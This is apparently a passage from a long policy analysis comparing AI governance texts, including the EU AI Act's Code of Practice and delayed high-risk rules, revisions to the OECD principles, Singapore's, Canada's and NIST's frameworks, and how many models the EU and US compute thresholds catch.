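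The chapter on general-purpose models states duties in broad terms. For example, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, but the Act does not specify which tests to run or what result is good enough. Companies can find that detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

In a note of November 2023, the presidency described its proposals as containing "only very limited obligations", with codes of practice to show how providers could meet them. One aim was to keep requirements up to date as markets and technology developed. Another was political, since France, Germany and Italy had argued that month for codes of conduct in place of binding rules on foundation models. A short chapter with a code attached gave Parliament the legal duties it wanted and left the most contentious details for later.

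This resembles the gradual approach that Schuett and colleagues recommend. It also makes revision easier, since the Commission and companies can change a code without amending the law.

The AI Office organised the drafting of the Code. Independent experts chaired the working groups and published three drafts for comment, and nearly a thousand stakeholders took part, according to Uuk. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the date set in the Act but three weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance.

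Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. More than twenty companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties, but must show in some other way that they meet them.

The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The European Union says that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of compliance. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act. The Commission now only assesses whether the Code is adequate and publishes the result.

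The Code may matter more in practice than its legal status suggests. The Commission has already called it adequate, so a company that follows it can expect fewer arguments over compliance than one that develops its own method. But a signatory could still break the law, so signing the Code does not prove compliance.

### How the high-risk rules slipped

The high-risk requirements also depend on harmonised standards, which are separate from the Act. The Act requires, for instance, that a high-risk system be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and the standards are supposed to explain how developers can demonstrate this. Developers may comply without the standards, but then they have to work out for themselves what an authority will accept.

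The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, seven months before negotiators agreed on the law they were meant to support. Both 2025 deadlines were missed, and only one standard was ready by October 2026, although most high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August.

The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if standards are late, but the Council of the EU deliberately limited the Commission's discretion to do so in its 2022 position. By 2026 these specifications were also late, as were the national authorities that would supervise companies.

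The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament adopted its position the following March by 569 votes to 45, with fixed new dates to give companies certainty. Negotiators reached a deal in May, Parliament gave final approval on 16 June, and the Omnibus took effect six days before the original deadline.

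Duties for stand-alone systems on the high-risk list, such as hiring software, were delayed by 16 months to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, were delayed by a year to 2 August 2028.

This looks much more like a failure to implement the law than obsolescence. Lawmakers kept the list of uses and did not decide that the requirements no longer suited the technology. *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, also concludes that the substance of the Act is largely unchanged.

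Changing technology probably explains some of the delay in the standards, since engineers may struggle to agree on how to measure the robustness of systems that keep being replaced. But it cannot explain why governments were slow to set up supervisory authorities. General-purpose models were also changing faster than most high-risk systems, yet their Code was ready before the duties applied.

The Code and the standards are not strictly comparable. The Code covers a small number of developers and gives them no presumption of compliance, while the standards must work for many industries and have greater legal effect, so there is more to negotiate. Still, the comparison suggests that a law can leave details until later if a public office runs the drafting on a tight schedule, but that doing so is risky when the law's start date depends on outside bodies that can miss their deadlines without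 penalty.

### The case for and against the Omnibus

The main argument for the delay is that companies would otherwise have had to comply without knowing how. They might have paid for assessments and then had to repeat them once the standards were published, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted the same requirement differently. The European Union concluded that keeping the original date was not worth the added cost.

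Supporters can also point out that the Omnibus strengthened some parts of the Act. It added the new bans and gave the AI Office sole supervision of most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns businesses not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause in regulation.

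The delay most obviously harms people whom high-risk systems assess before the rules apply. An applicant rejected by hiring software in early 2027 will not have the protections originally scheduled for August 2026.

The Act's high-risk rules do not cover a system already on the market when they begin to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the requirements, as long as it made no significant design change. Older systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

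The exemption's effect will depend on what counts as a significant change. Developers update AI software often, so many older systems may come under the rules fairly soon. But the exemption gives companies a reason to avoid large redesigns, including some that would make a system safer.

Other changes have little to do with late standards. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Companies now have to take measures to support staff learning, but need not guarantee any particular level. AI in machinery moved largely to separate product rules, and more small firms can use simplified procedures. There is a reasonable argument for each change, but together they make it hard to describe the Omnibus as only a change to deadlines. Morgan Lewis says the amendments followed "sustained industry pressure" as well as concern about missing guidance.

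On balance, postponing the requirements was defensible once the standards were this late. Letting the exemption for older systems move with the deadline is harder to defend, because lawmakers could have delayed the rules and still required systems sold during the delay to comply afterwards.

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the remaining standards are not ready. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to either enforce requirements that companies have no agreed way to meet or postpone them again. Companies that prepared for August 2026 have already seen the deadline move once, and may be slower to spend money preparing for the next one.

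## The OECD principles, national guidance and the NIST framework compared edition by edition

The OECD principles are not binding, so they have no start date to postpone. NIST's framework and Singapore's guidance are also voluntary, and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds only the federal government. Each issuer has revised or extended its text without the bargaining between institutions that slowed the AI Act. These texts are therefore a good test of the prediction that principles keep their wording while the guidance beneath them changes.

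### The definition needed repair before the principles did

The OECD first had to revise its definition of an AI system, which determines what the principles cover. Its digital policy committee approved new wording on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it on 8 November.

| Part of the definition | 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" |
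| How the system works | Not covered | It infers from its input how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | The same, plus "content" |
| What the outputs influence | "Real or virtual environments" | "Physical or virtual environments" |
| Differences between systems | Autonomy | Autonomy, and how far a system adapts after deployment |

The change to the objectives probably matters most. A programmer who writes chess software states the goal of the game, but a company that trains a chatbot on millions of examples never writes down everything it should aim for. A lawyer could therefore have argued that no human had defined the chatbot's objectives.

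Adding "content" settled a smaller doubt about whether the definition covered chatbots. The 2019 definition arguably did already, because a chatbot writes an essay by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment, but only a reader who knew how the software worked could have seen that. The OECD calls the edit a clarification, which seems fair.

A month later, EU negotiators agreed the AI Act with a definition of AI close to the OECD's revised one. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights also uses the revised wording, according to the OECD's five-year review (OECD, 2024).

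The United States borrowed the OECD definition earlier and has kept the older version. Congress defined AI in a law that Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* dates to 1 January 2021, and that definition still refers to human-defined objectives and does not mention content. The OECD counts the United States among the jurisdictions using its definition, but the wording it prints beneath that list is the 2023 version, which the federal statute does not match.

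The OECD can revise its definition in a few weeks, but every legislature that copied the old text into law then has to amend its own law. NIST avoided part of this problem by adapting the definition when it borrowed it. In January 2023, ten months before the OECD's revision, NIST dropped "human-defined" and wrote that systems generate outputs "such as" predictions, which allows for essays and pictures.

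### What the OECD added in 2024

The OECD revised its AI principles in May 2024. It kept all five principles for trustworthy AI and all five recommendations to governments, but changed three of the ten headings. Most of the additions in the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) are under the principles for trustworthy AI.

| Principle | Main changes in 2024 |
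|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Names environmental sustainability |
| Human rights and democratic values (formerly "human-centred values and fairness") | Adds misinformation, misuse, and uses outside a system's intended purpose |
| Transparency and explainability | Asks for information on what a system can and cannot do |
| Robustness, security and safety | Asks for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that risks undue harm |
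| Accountability | Takes over traceability and risk management from the safety principle; names intellectual property and labour rights |

Most of these changes spell out what the 2019 text already implied. The safety principle, for example, always covered foreseeable misuse, and a system that nobody can shut down would be hard to call safe under either edition. Misinformation comes closest to a real gap, because the 2019 principles did not mention it and generative AI then made convincing false text and images very cheap to produce.

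The prediction about principles was fairly accurate. The OECD did not need to drop any principle or add one for generative AI. But the wording changed more than the theory suggests, and some of the new detail, such as the list of things an AI developer should disclose, is what one would expect to find in guidance.

Some of the changes came from developments in policy rather than technology. The OECD added language on "interoperable" governance because many countries had started making AI policy, and companies operating across borders would otherwise face conflicting rules.

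The OECD's digital policy committee must next report on the principles by May 2029, five years after the revision, and then at least every ten years, which is a long interval for this subject. The OECD can revise sooner, as it did with the definition, but is not required to.

### Do principles last because they commit nobody to anything?

The best-known objection to AI principles dates from 2019, the same year as the OECD's. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) begins by comparing AI with medicine. AI principles had by then converged on a set that closely resembles the principles of medical ethics (Oxford Internet Institute, *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist*, 2019). Principles work tolerably well in medicine, so it was tempting to expect the same in AI.

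Mittelstadt argues that medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

- **Common aims and fiduciary duties.** A doctor has a duty to act in the patient's interest. A developer has no such duty to the people whose data it uses or whose loan applications its software scores.
- **A professional history with settled norms.** Doctors can draw on a long record of what good practice means in particular cases.
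- **Proven methods for turning principles into practice.** A hospital has established ways of obtaining consent, for instance. In 2019 there was no comparable way of making a model fair.
- **Legal and professional accountability.** A doctor who behaves badly can face sanctions from the profession as well as the courts.

This argument is about conduct and doesn't directly address how long principles last. But it suggests that principles may survive because they require nothing definite from anyone, which gives companies no reason to lobby against them.

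Events in Washington give that explanation some support. In May 2024 the United States, as an OECD member, backed the revision that added misinformation and environmental sustainability to principles that already named diversity. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to drop misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. The United States still adheres to the OECD principles and has broken no obligation, because the principles are not binding.

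*Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's website, gives the standard defence of non-binding principles. It argues that countries with different laws and resources can implement them in their own way and at a manageable pace, and that adopting them is still a strong commitment by a government. But it also concedes that principles "alone cannot shape trustworthy AI", a phrase close to the title of Mittelstadt's paper.

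The evidence that governments acted on the principles is extensive but weak. By January 2024 the OECD's database held 1,020 AI policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, and 41 of the 46 countries then adhering had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. However, governments report these initiatives themselves, and many would surely have written an AI strategy without the OECD. The influence is clearer where a government openly drew on the principles, as Korea did in its AI ethics standards and the UK did in its cross-sector principles.

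When the OECD surveyed adhering governments for its review, most said the principles had helped them, but some had trouble turning such broad aims into practical measures. Mittelstadt had raised this problem five years earlier, in his third point. Several governments also said principles would not be enough without regulation.

Since 2019, governments and standards bodies have partly supplied two of the four missing elements, methods and accountability. Risk frameworks provide methods, though few are proven. Accountability, where it exists, comes from laws such as the AI Act, which regulators can enforce even if a developer doesn't know the principles. Developers still have no duty to users comparable to a doctor's duty to a patient.

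On balance, the objection is right about the five principles but less convincing about the definition. A definition also commits nobody until a legislature copies it, but the OECD's had to be exact enough for legislatures to use, which is also why it became outdated sooner than the principles.

### Singapore adds editions, Canada keeps revising one text

Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019, before the OECD adopted its principles, and a second edition a year later. It gave companies guidance based on two principles: that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be human-centric. The rest was practical advice on internal governance, human involvement, operations and dealing with customers.

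The framework advised companies, for example, to choose how closely a person should supervise an AI decision based on how likely the decision was to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. A shop could let software recommend products on its own, but a hospital using software to suggest diagnoses would want a doctor to make each decision.

Singapore published a separate framework for generative AI in May 2024 rather than rewriting this one. The new framework has nine topics, including incident reporting and content provenance (ways to show where a picture or text came from). In January 2026 Singapore published another for AI agents. The 2020 edition still covers older kinds of AI, such as software that scores or recommends.

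The original advice is hard to apply to agents because they take many steps towards a goal. A person cannot sensibly approve every step, and approving only the final result may come too late if the agent has already deleted a file or sent a payment. The agentic edition therefore recommends limiting in advance what an agent can access and do, and choosing the points where it must stop for a person's approval. It also warns that people may approve things out of habit.

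Adding editions is quick, and a company that uses only older software can ignore the new ones. But a company that builds an agent on a generative model and uses it to make recommendations may need all three, and has to work out how they fit together. Separate editions also make the first framework look more durable than it would if Singapore had tried to extend it to agents.

Canada chose a single text, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. Federal departments had to comply from April 2020. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions about people, or help officials make them, whatever technique the systems use. A department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system at one of four levels. Level I is for decisions with little effect that are easy to reverse, and level IV is for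 those with very serious, irreversible effects.

The requirements become stricter at higher levels, and at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. The approach combines a process with thresholds, but the thresholds are based on the effect on people instead of the machine's technical properties, so better hardware does not make them out of date. A decision about someone's immigration status is as serious when a large language model helps to make it as when a simple scoring formula does.

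The directive originally provided for a review every six months, but the government could not keep to that schedule. By April 2023 it had completed three reviews instead of about eight, and it changed the interval to two years. The third review also extended the directive to decisions about the government's own staff and required departments to publish summaries of outside experts' reviews. The government amended the directive again in June 2025.

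Officials can keep to a two-year cycle but not a six-month one, so the two-year cycle seems better. It is also much faster than the OECD's, and the amendments changed what departments have to do.

Even so, the directive covers only AI used in administrative decisions. Drafting a speech with a chatbot falls outside it, so Canada published separate guidance on generative AI in September 2023. The directive also left out systems that departments had developed or bought before April 2020, much as the EU's high-risk rules leave out older products. Canada, like Singapore, kept its main text stable partly by covering new technology in separate documents.

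### How the NIST framework works

NIST released its framework eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. Congress had ordered it in the National AI Initiative Act, and NIST held public workshops and published two drafts for comment while writing it. The framework is for organisations of any size, in any industry, that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

The NIST framework describes the characteristics of a trustworthy system and what an organisation should do to achieve them. Trustworthy systems are valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, and protective of privacy. They are also fair, meaning that the organisation manages harmful bias. These characteristics resemble the OECD's principles. They can conflict with each other. For instance, a company may need data on people's ethnicity to test for bias, but collecting it reduces their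 privacy.

The work itself falls under four functions. Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts X-rays by urgency.

- **Govern** means deciding who is responsible and what rules apply. The hospital would name someone with the authority to switch the software off. This function runs through all the others.
- **Map** means understanding the setting. Staff would establish which patients the software affects, what happens if it misses a fracture, and whether the developer tested it on similar patients.
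- **Measure** means testing and tracking. The hospital would compare the software's ranking with radiologists' judgements, and check whether it does worse for some groups.
- **Manage** means acting on the results. The hospital might use the software only during the day, when a radiologist can check it, or decide not to use it at all.

NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome, such as having a process for retiring systems safely. It does not set minimum performance levels, so the hospital decides how many missed fractures are too many, subject to any applicable medical law.

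This is management-based regulation in Coglianese and Lazer's sense, except that there is no regulator and nobody inspects the plan. The approach helps the framework last because it contains very little that a new kind of model could make wrong. An organisation needs to know who is responsible for a system and how well it works, whether the system is a scoring formula or an agent.

NIST planned for revision from the start. It calls the framework a "living document", numbers its versions so that readers can tell major changes from minor ones, and expects a formal review with outside input by 2028.

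### New profiles around an unchanged core

NIST adapts its framework to new technology mainly through profiles, which apply it to a particular technology or industry. Its profile for generative AI, published on 26 July 2024, describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confidently stated falsehoods and easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons. It also lists just over 200 suggested actions for managing them.

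NIST attached each of these actions to a subcategory of the 2023 core without needing a new function or category. This is reasonable evidence that the core suited generative AI, though a core this general could accommodate almost anything. The useful detail is in the profile, which NIST published twenty months after ChatGPT's release.

NIST wrote the generative AI profile in response to Executive Order 14110. Once published, the profile no longer depended on the order, and NIST still offers it on the framework's page although President Trump revoked the order.

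NIST's next draft profile adapts a different framework, its older Cybersecurity Framework, to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), published on 16 December 2025, covers protecting AI systems against attack, using AI in defence, and defending against attackers who use AI. NIST took comments until the end of January 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. The project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the comments as still under review.

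Using the older framework made sense because security teams already work with it and many AI-enabled attacks exploit ordinary software weaknesses. As a result, the AI framework does not contain all of NIST's advice on AI risk.

On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. A concept note comes before a draft, so operators don't have the guidance yet. The framework's page lists no profile for AI agents, though Singapore has had guidance for them since January 2026.

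The core has therefore held up better than the system for updating the advice around it. NIST can add a profile without changing the core. Kaplow's analysis favours this kind of revision because it requires little work, but the revisions have not been fast.

### The revision that came from the White House

The only revision anyone has ordered to the framework's core so far is political. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 listed topics for NIST to remove, without finding that the framework had failed to deal with new models.

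The deletions would be few, but they would affect the framework's core. One of the six categories under "govern" covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risk. NIST reasoned in 2023 that a more varied team would notice more ways a system could harm people. It could keep that aim in different words or drop the category.

The plan did not direct NIST to remove fairness from the trustworthiness characteristics, and a company could still test its hiring software for bias after the revision. Discrimination law applies to such software anyway. The revision matters more for misinformation, which fewer laws address and which the OECD had just added to its principles.

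NIST's page still described the revision as in progress in August 2026, more than a year after the plan. Organisations are using version 1.0 knowing that some of it will be removed, though nobody outside government can say exactly which passages. Companies can handle this uncertainty more easily than a moving legal deadline, because they can keep using the old version.

Congress told NIST to produce a framework but left the contents to the agency, which the White House directs, so the statute did not protect this wording. Because NIST can revise the framework without Congress, technical updates are easy, and so was the political one.

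### A new name for the old definition

A year later, on 29 September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in official correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. The White House said that current systems far exceed what people had in mind when they first used the older term.

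But the order took its definition of SI from the 2021 statute, so SI legally means what AI meant before. That definition, which is close to the OECD's from 2019, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions towards goals people set, including spam filters. AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for something that would surpass human abilities, so federal documents now apply the word to far more systems than the industry does.

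Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Statutes stay as they are until Congress changes them. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of SI and any changes to the statutory definition of AI. If Congress acted on such a proposal, the effect could be much greater than a change of name, because other federal laws rely on the statutory definition of AI.

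NIST complied quickly but incompletely. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its new title by 30 September, but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under that name. The cybersecurity project became the Cyber SI Profile, and its page now discusses "Generative SI", but the downloadable draft has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

Other agencies are also inconsistent in using the term "superintelligence" (SI), according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The Department of Energy announced awards for SI research, but six of the twelve projects had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

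The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), warns of problems if federal vocabulary diverges from the terms used in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. For now this is mostly a nuisance, because a company bidding for a federal contract can correctly read SI as AI. It would become a real problem if the two terms were defined differently, or if NIST renamed a document that state laws cite by title.

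### Who uses the NIST framework, and whether it works

Several states cite the NIST framework in their laws. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company can avoid liability for a violation it finds through internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. A 2025 Montana law points operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to the NIST framework when they write their risk policies. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, also relied on the framework.

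Texas refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so the state's standard will change whenever NIST updates the document. This avoids the trouble Congress has with its fixed 2021 definition. It also lets the federal government change what Texas companies must do to use the defence, without a vote in Texas.

A Texas court may also have to decide whether a company has "substantially" complied with the framework, which NIST wrote as voluntary advice with no threshold for compliance. A company could carry out many of the suggested actions and still leave out the one that mattered. The court would have to set the threshold itself, much as Kaplow describes.

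The framework has also spread abroad. In October 2023 NIST and Singapore published a mapping between the framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit, so that a company using one could see which parts of the other it had already covered.

It is hard to say how many organisations use the NIST framework. NIST publishes examples from those that do, which show that the framework is usable but not how common it is. Since it is voluntary, nobody has to report using it, and a company can truthfully say it "follows" NIST after only appointing a committee and writing a policy. A survey that asked companies whether they had adopted the framework would count that company the same as one that tests every system and withdraws those that fail.

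Adoption also does not show that the framework reduces risk. In the 2023 text, NIST left for future work the question of how effective the framework is, including whether it makes AI systems measurably more trustworthy. A convincing study would compare how often AI systems failed or hurt someone at similar organisations with and without the framework. It would also have to account for the likelihood that the organisations adopting it are the careful ones, which would have had fewer failures anyway.

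## How many models the compute thresholds catch

NIST's framework contains no technical numbers, so faster chips cannot make it out of date. The AI Act's test for systemic risk relies heavily on one compute threshold, which has stayed at 10^25 FLOP while companies have trained larger models. If thresholds age faster than the duties attached to them, as legal theory predicts, the effect should be easy to see in the AI Act.

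### How a model enters the stricter class

Article 51 of the Act places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class in either of two cases. The first is that the model matches or exceeds the most advanced models, which the Act presumes of any model above 10^25 FLOP. The second is that the Commission designates a model below that threshold because it is just as capable or has an equivalent impact. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* lists test results, the number of users and access to tools among the factors the Commission considers.

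The law, as quoted in the European Commission's *Article 52*, gives providers two weeks to report a model from the day it crosses the compute threshold, or from the day they know it will. Companies reserve their chips well in advance, so the two weeks will usually start before training ends.

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission, but it bears the burden of proof. It may argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, or that the model poses no systemic risk for some other reason. According to the Commission, the extra duties apply from the day the model crosses the threshold, and a successful challenge lifts them only from the day the provider is told of the decision, so even a provider with a good case has reason to comply while it waits.

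The two reasons the Act mentions for changing the threshold by delegated act, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, support opposite changes. Better algorithms let a smaller training run produce a very capable model, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes large runs cheaper, so unremarkable models pass the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

### Which side of the line is a model on?

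The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens, needs a refinement for many recent models. A "mixture of experts" model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so only those active parameters count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

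That is a third of the EU's threshold. Mistakenly using all 671 billion of the model's parameters in the calculation would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is far above the threshold.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends the simple formula for most cases. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 4.06 × 10^25 from a much more detailed calculation. The study also notes that the later stages of training took about a fifth of the compute for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3. Adding that to the figure above gives roughly 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still under half the threshold.

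The other method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, their running time and the share of their capacity that the training used. The Commission accepts either method and asks for accuracy within 30%, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. That margin makes no difference for a model at 10^26. But the provider of a model that used 1.2 × 10^25 could estimate 0.9 × 10^25, which is within the margin, and might conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report.

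The usual threshold in the United States is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used that figure for its main reporting threshold, and later US texts did the same. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated how much it would cost to reach each threshold. He assumed a chip that performs 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 3.5 million chip-hours and cost $7 million. After adding 50% for bugs and failed runs, he estimated about $10 million for the EU threshold and $104 million for the US one.

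### From four models to more than thirty

The best public counts come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI models. According to its *Data on AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch's data to count four such models by the end of 2023 (when EU negotiators were settling the threshold), 24 by the end of 2024, and about 30 in April 2025.

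The EU AI Act's compute threshold covered a handful of models when negotiators reached the political deal in December 2023. People often give the same count for when the Act passed, but by the time the EU published the law in July 2024, companies had released at least a dozen models that Epoch now places at or above the threshold, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Some of those estimates came later, so the lower count partly reflects what outsiders knew at the time.

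Epoch AI's list runs to mid-2025 and has 33 models above the threshold, plus 22 that are probably below it but might not be. The number above the threshold in December 2026 must be much higher, because developers have released several new generations of models since mid-2025.

The higher US threshold, 10^26 operations, took longer to catch any models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) noted that no publicly known model had reached it as of May 2024. The first to do so in Epoch's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

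### Why published counts disagree

Companies seldom publish their training compute, so most of these figures are estimates. Epoch AI has high-precision estimates for only nine of the 33 models on its list, and it took just one of those figures, for Inflection-2, directly from the developer's announcement. It labels the estimates for ten other models speculative. In its wider database, it uses that label for figures that could be wrong by a factor of up to thirty in either direction.

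For some models, Epoch estimates training compute from test scores, based on how scores rise with compute among models whose compute it knows. When Epoch tried this on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one of these tests, the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually used 7.9 × 10^24, and so wrongly placed it above the EU's threshold.

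Counts also depend on which models a researcher includes. Epoch AI's forecasts cover "notable" models, which are highly cited, widely used, expensive, historically important or the best at something. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. The gap should be much smaller at 10^25 FLOP, because a model that costs millions of dollars to train is usually notable for its cost alone.

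The count also depends on what is considered one model. Epoch's forecasts treat DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a single model because R1 was made by training V3 further, but its list of 33 has separate entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which may share a base with other models on the list. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider builds from one large training run as the same model, so an official count might be lower than Epoch's.

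A legal count would also differ because the Act covers only models on the EU market, and the list includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training. Kumar and Manning were unsure whether video generators would count as general-purpose models. The Commission later said in its guidelines that they normally do, so OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo models would probably remain in the legal count.

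Companies that modify someone else's model could add to the total, but the guidelines generally treat them as providers of a new model only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, which few are likely to do.

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The list can draw on providers' notifications, which are better evidence than test scores.

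### The forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning estimated how much computation the world would devote to AI each year, then divided it among models of different sizes.

They first averaged estimates from two sources of how fast total AI compute was growing, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year, giving the lower figure three times the weight, and got about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and to running finished models.

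The simulations divided training compute according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, in which most of it went to a few very large models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90%. The largest single run in the simulations used between 5% and 50% of a year's training compute. Each of the thousand simulations drew models at random until the compute for each size range ran out.

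| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The first figure in each cell is the median, and the range covers 90% of the simulations. The totals are cumulative, so they include old models that companies may have withdrawn by then. They also grow by more each year. The median number of models above the EU's threshold rises by 32 during 2026 and by 48 during 2028.

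The method estimates 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, encouragingly close to Epoch's count of 24. The ranges also contain the real figures for every year from 2020 to 2023, but this is limited evidence of accuracy because Kumar and Manning fitted their model to data that included those years. They say the 3-to-1 weighting of the growth rates is subjective and the medians are probably too low, since the data leave out models that are not notable.

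Epoch's own forecast is similar, at about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. But both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent.

Erben and colleagues' projections of the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007. These forecasts are too uncertain for a policy to rely on an exact figure, but in all of them a fixed threshold catches more models each year.

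Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. The median number of new models above it would stay at 14 to 16 a year through 2028, with a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35. The comparable yearly figure for a fixed 10^25 threshold is the 48 new models it would catch in 2028, not the total of 165.

### Did the EU catch more than it expected?

Very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many companies had spent $10 million, probably including Mistral in France. Clark therefore predicted that the EU would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems" than it expected when it drafted the law.

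Clark seems to have been right about the systems. Epoch later put Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold, as Clark had guessed. It is less clear whether the prediction about companies was right. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from only twelve developers, and some, such as Huawei and Saudi Aramco, may not offer their models in the EU. Twelve is more than the "handful of companies" the Commission described in early 2025, but not far more.

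It is also within the range assumed by the independent experts who chaired the work on the Code of Practice's safety chapter. In a July 2025 statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had drafted the chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. They thought the 10^25 threshold might have been appropriate when the Act passed, but warned that it could soon catch much more than the most advanced models.

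The chairs urged the Commission to use its existing tools. It could update the threshold, set up a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, consider thresholds based on capability, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

Their concern is understandable, since they had written demanding procedures for companies like Google and OpenAI. A smaller firm with a mid-range model could find the same procedures very expensive. But the chapter ties the depth of an assessment to the size of the risk, lets providers reuse earlier assessments that still apply, and says simplified compliance should be possible for small firms. If the AI Office applies those provisions generously, catching too many models will be less expensive than the raw count suggests.

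### When is a large count a fault?

Catching many models is a fault only if they are not the dangerous ones, and a count cannot tell anyone that.

Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the Act's threshold, so the Act presumes that GPT-4 matches the most advanced models. It did in 2023, but it plainly no longer does in December 2026. By the Act's own definition, the threshold now catches models it should not, and it will catch more of them each year.

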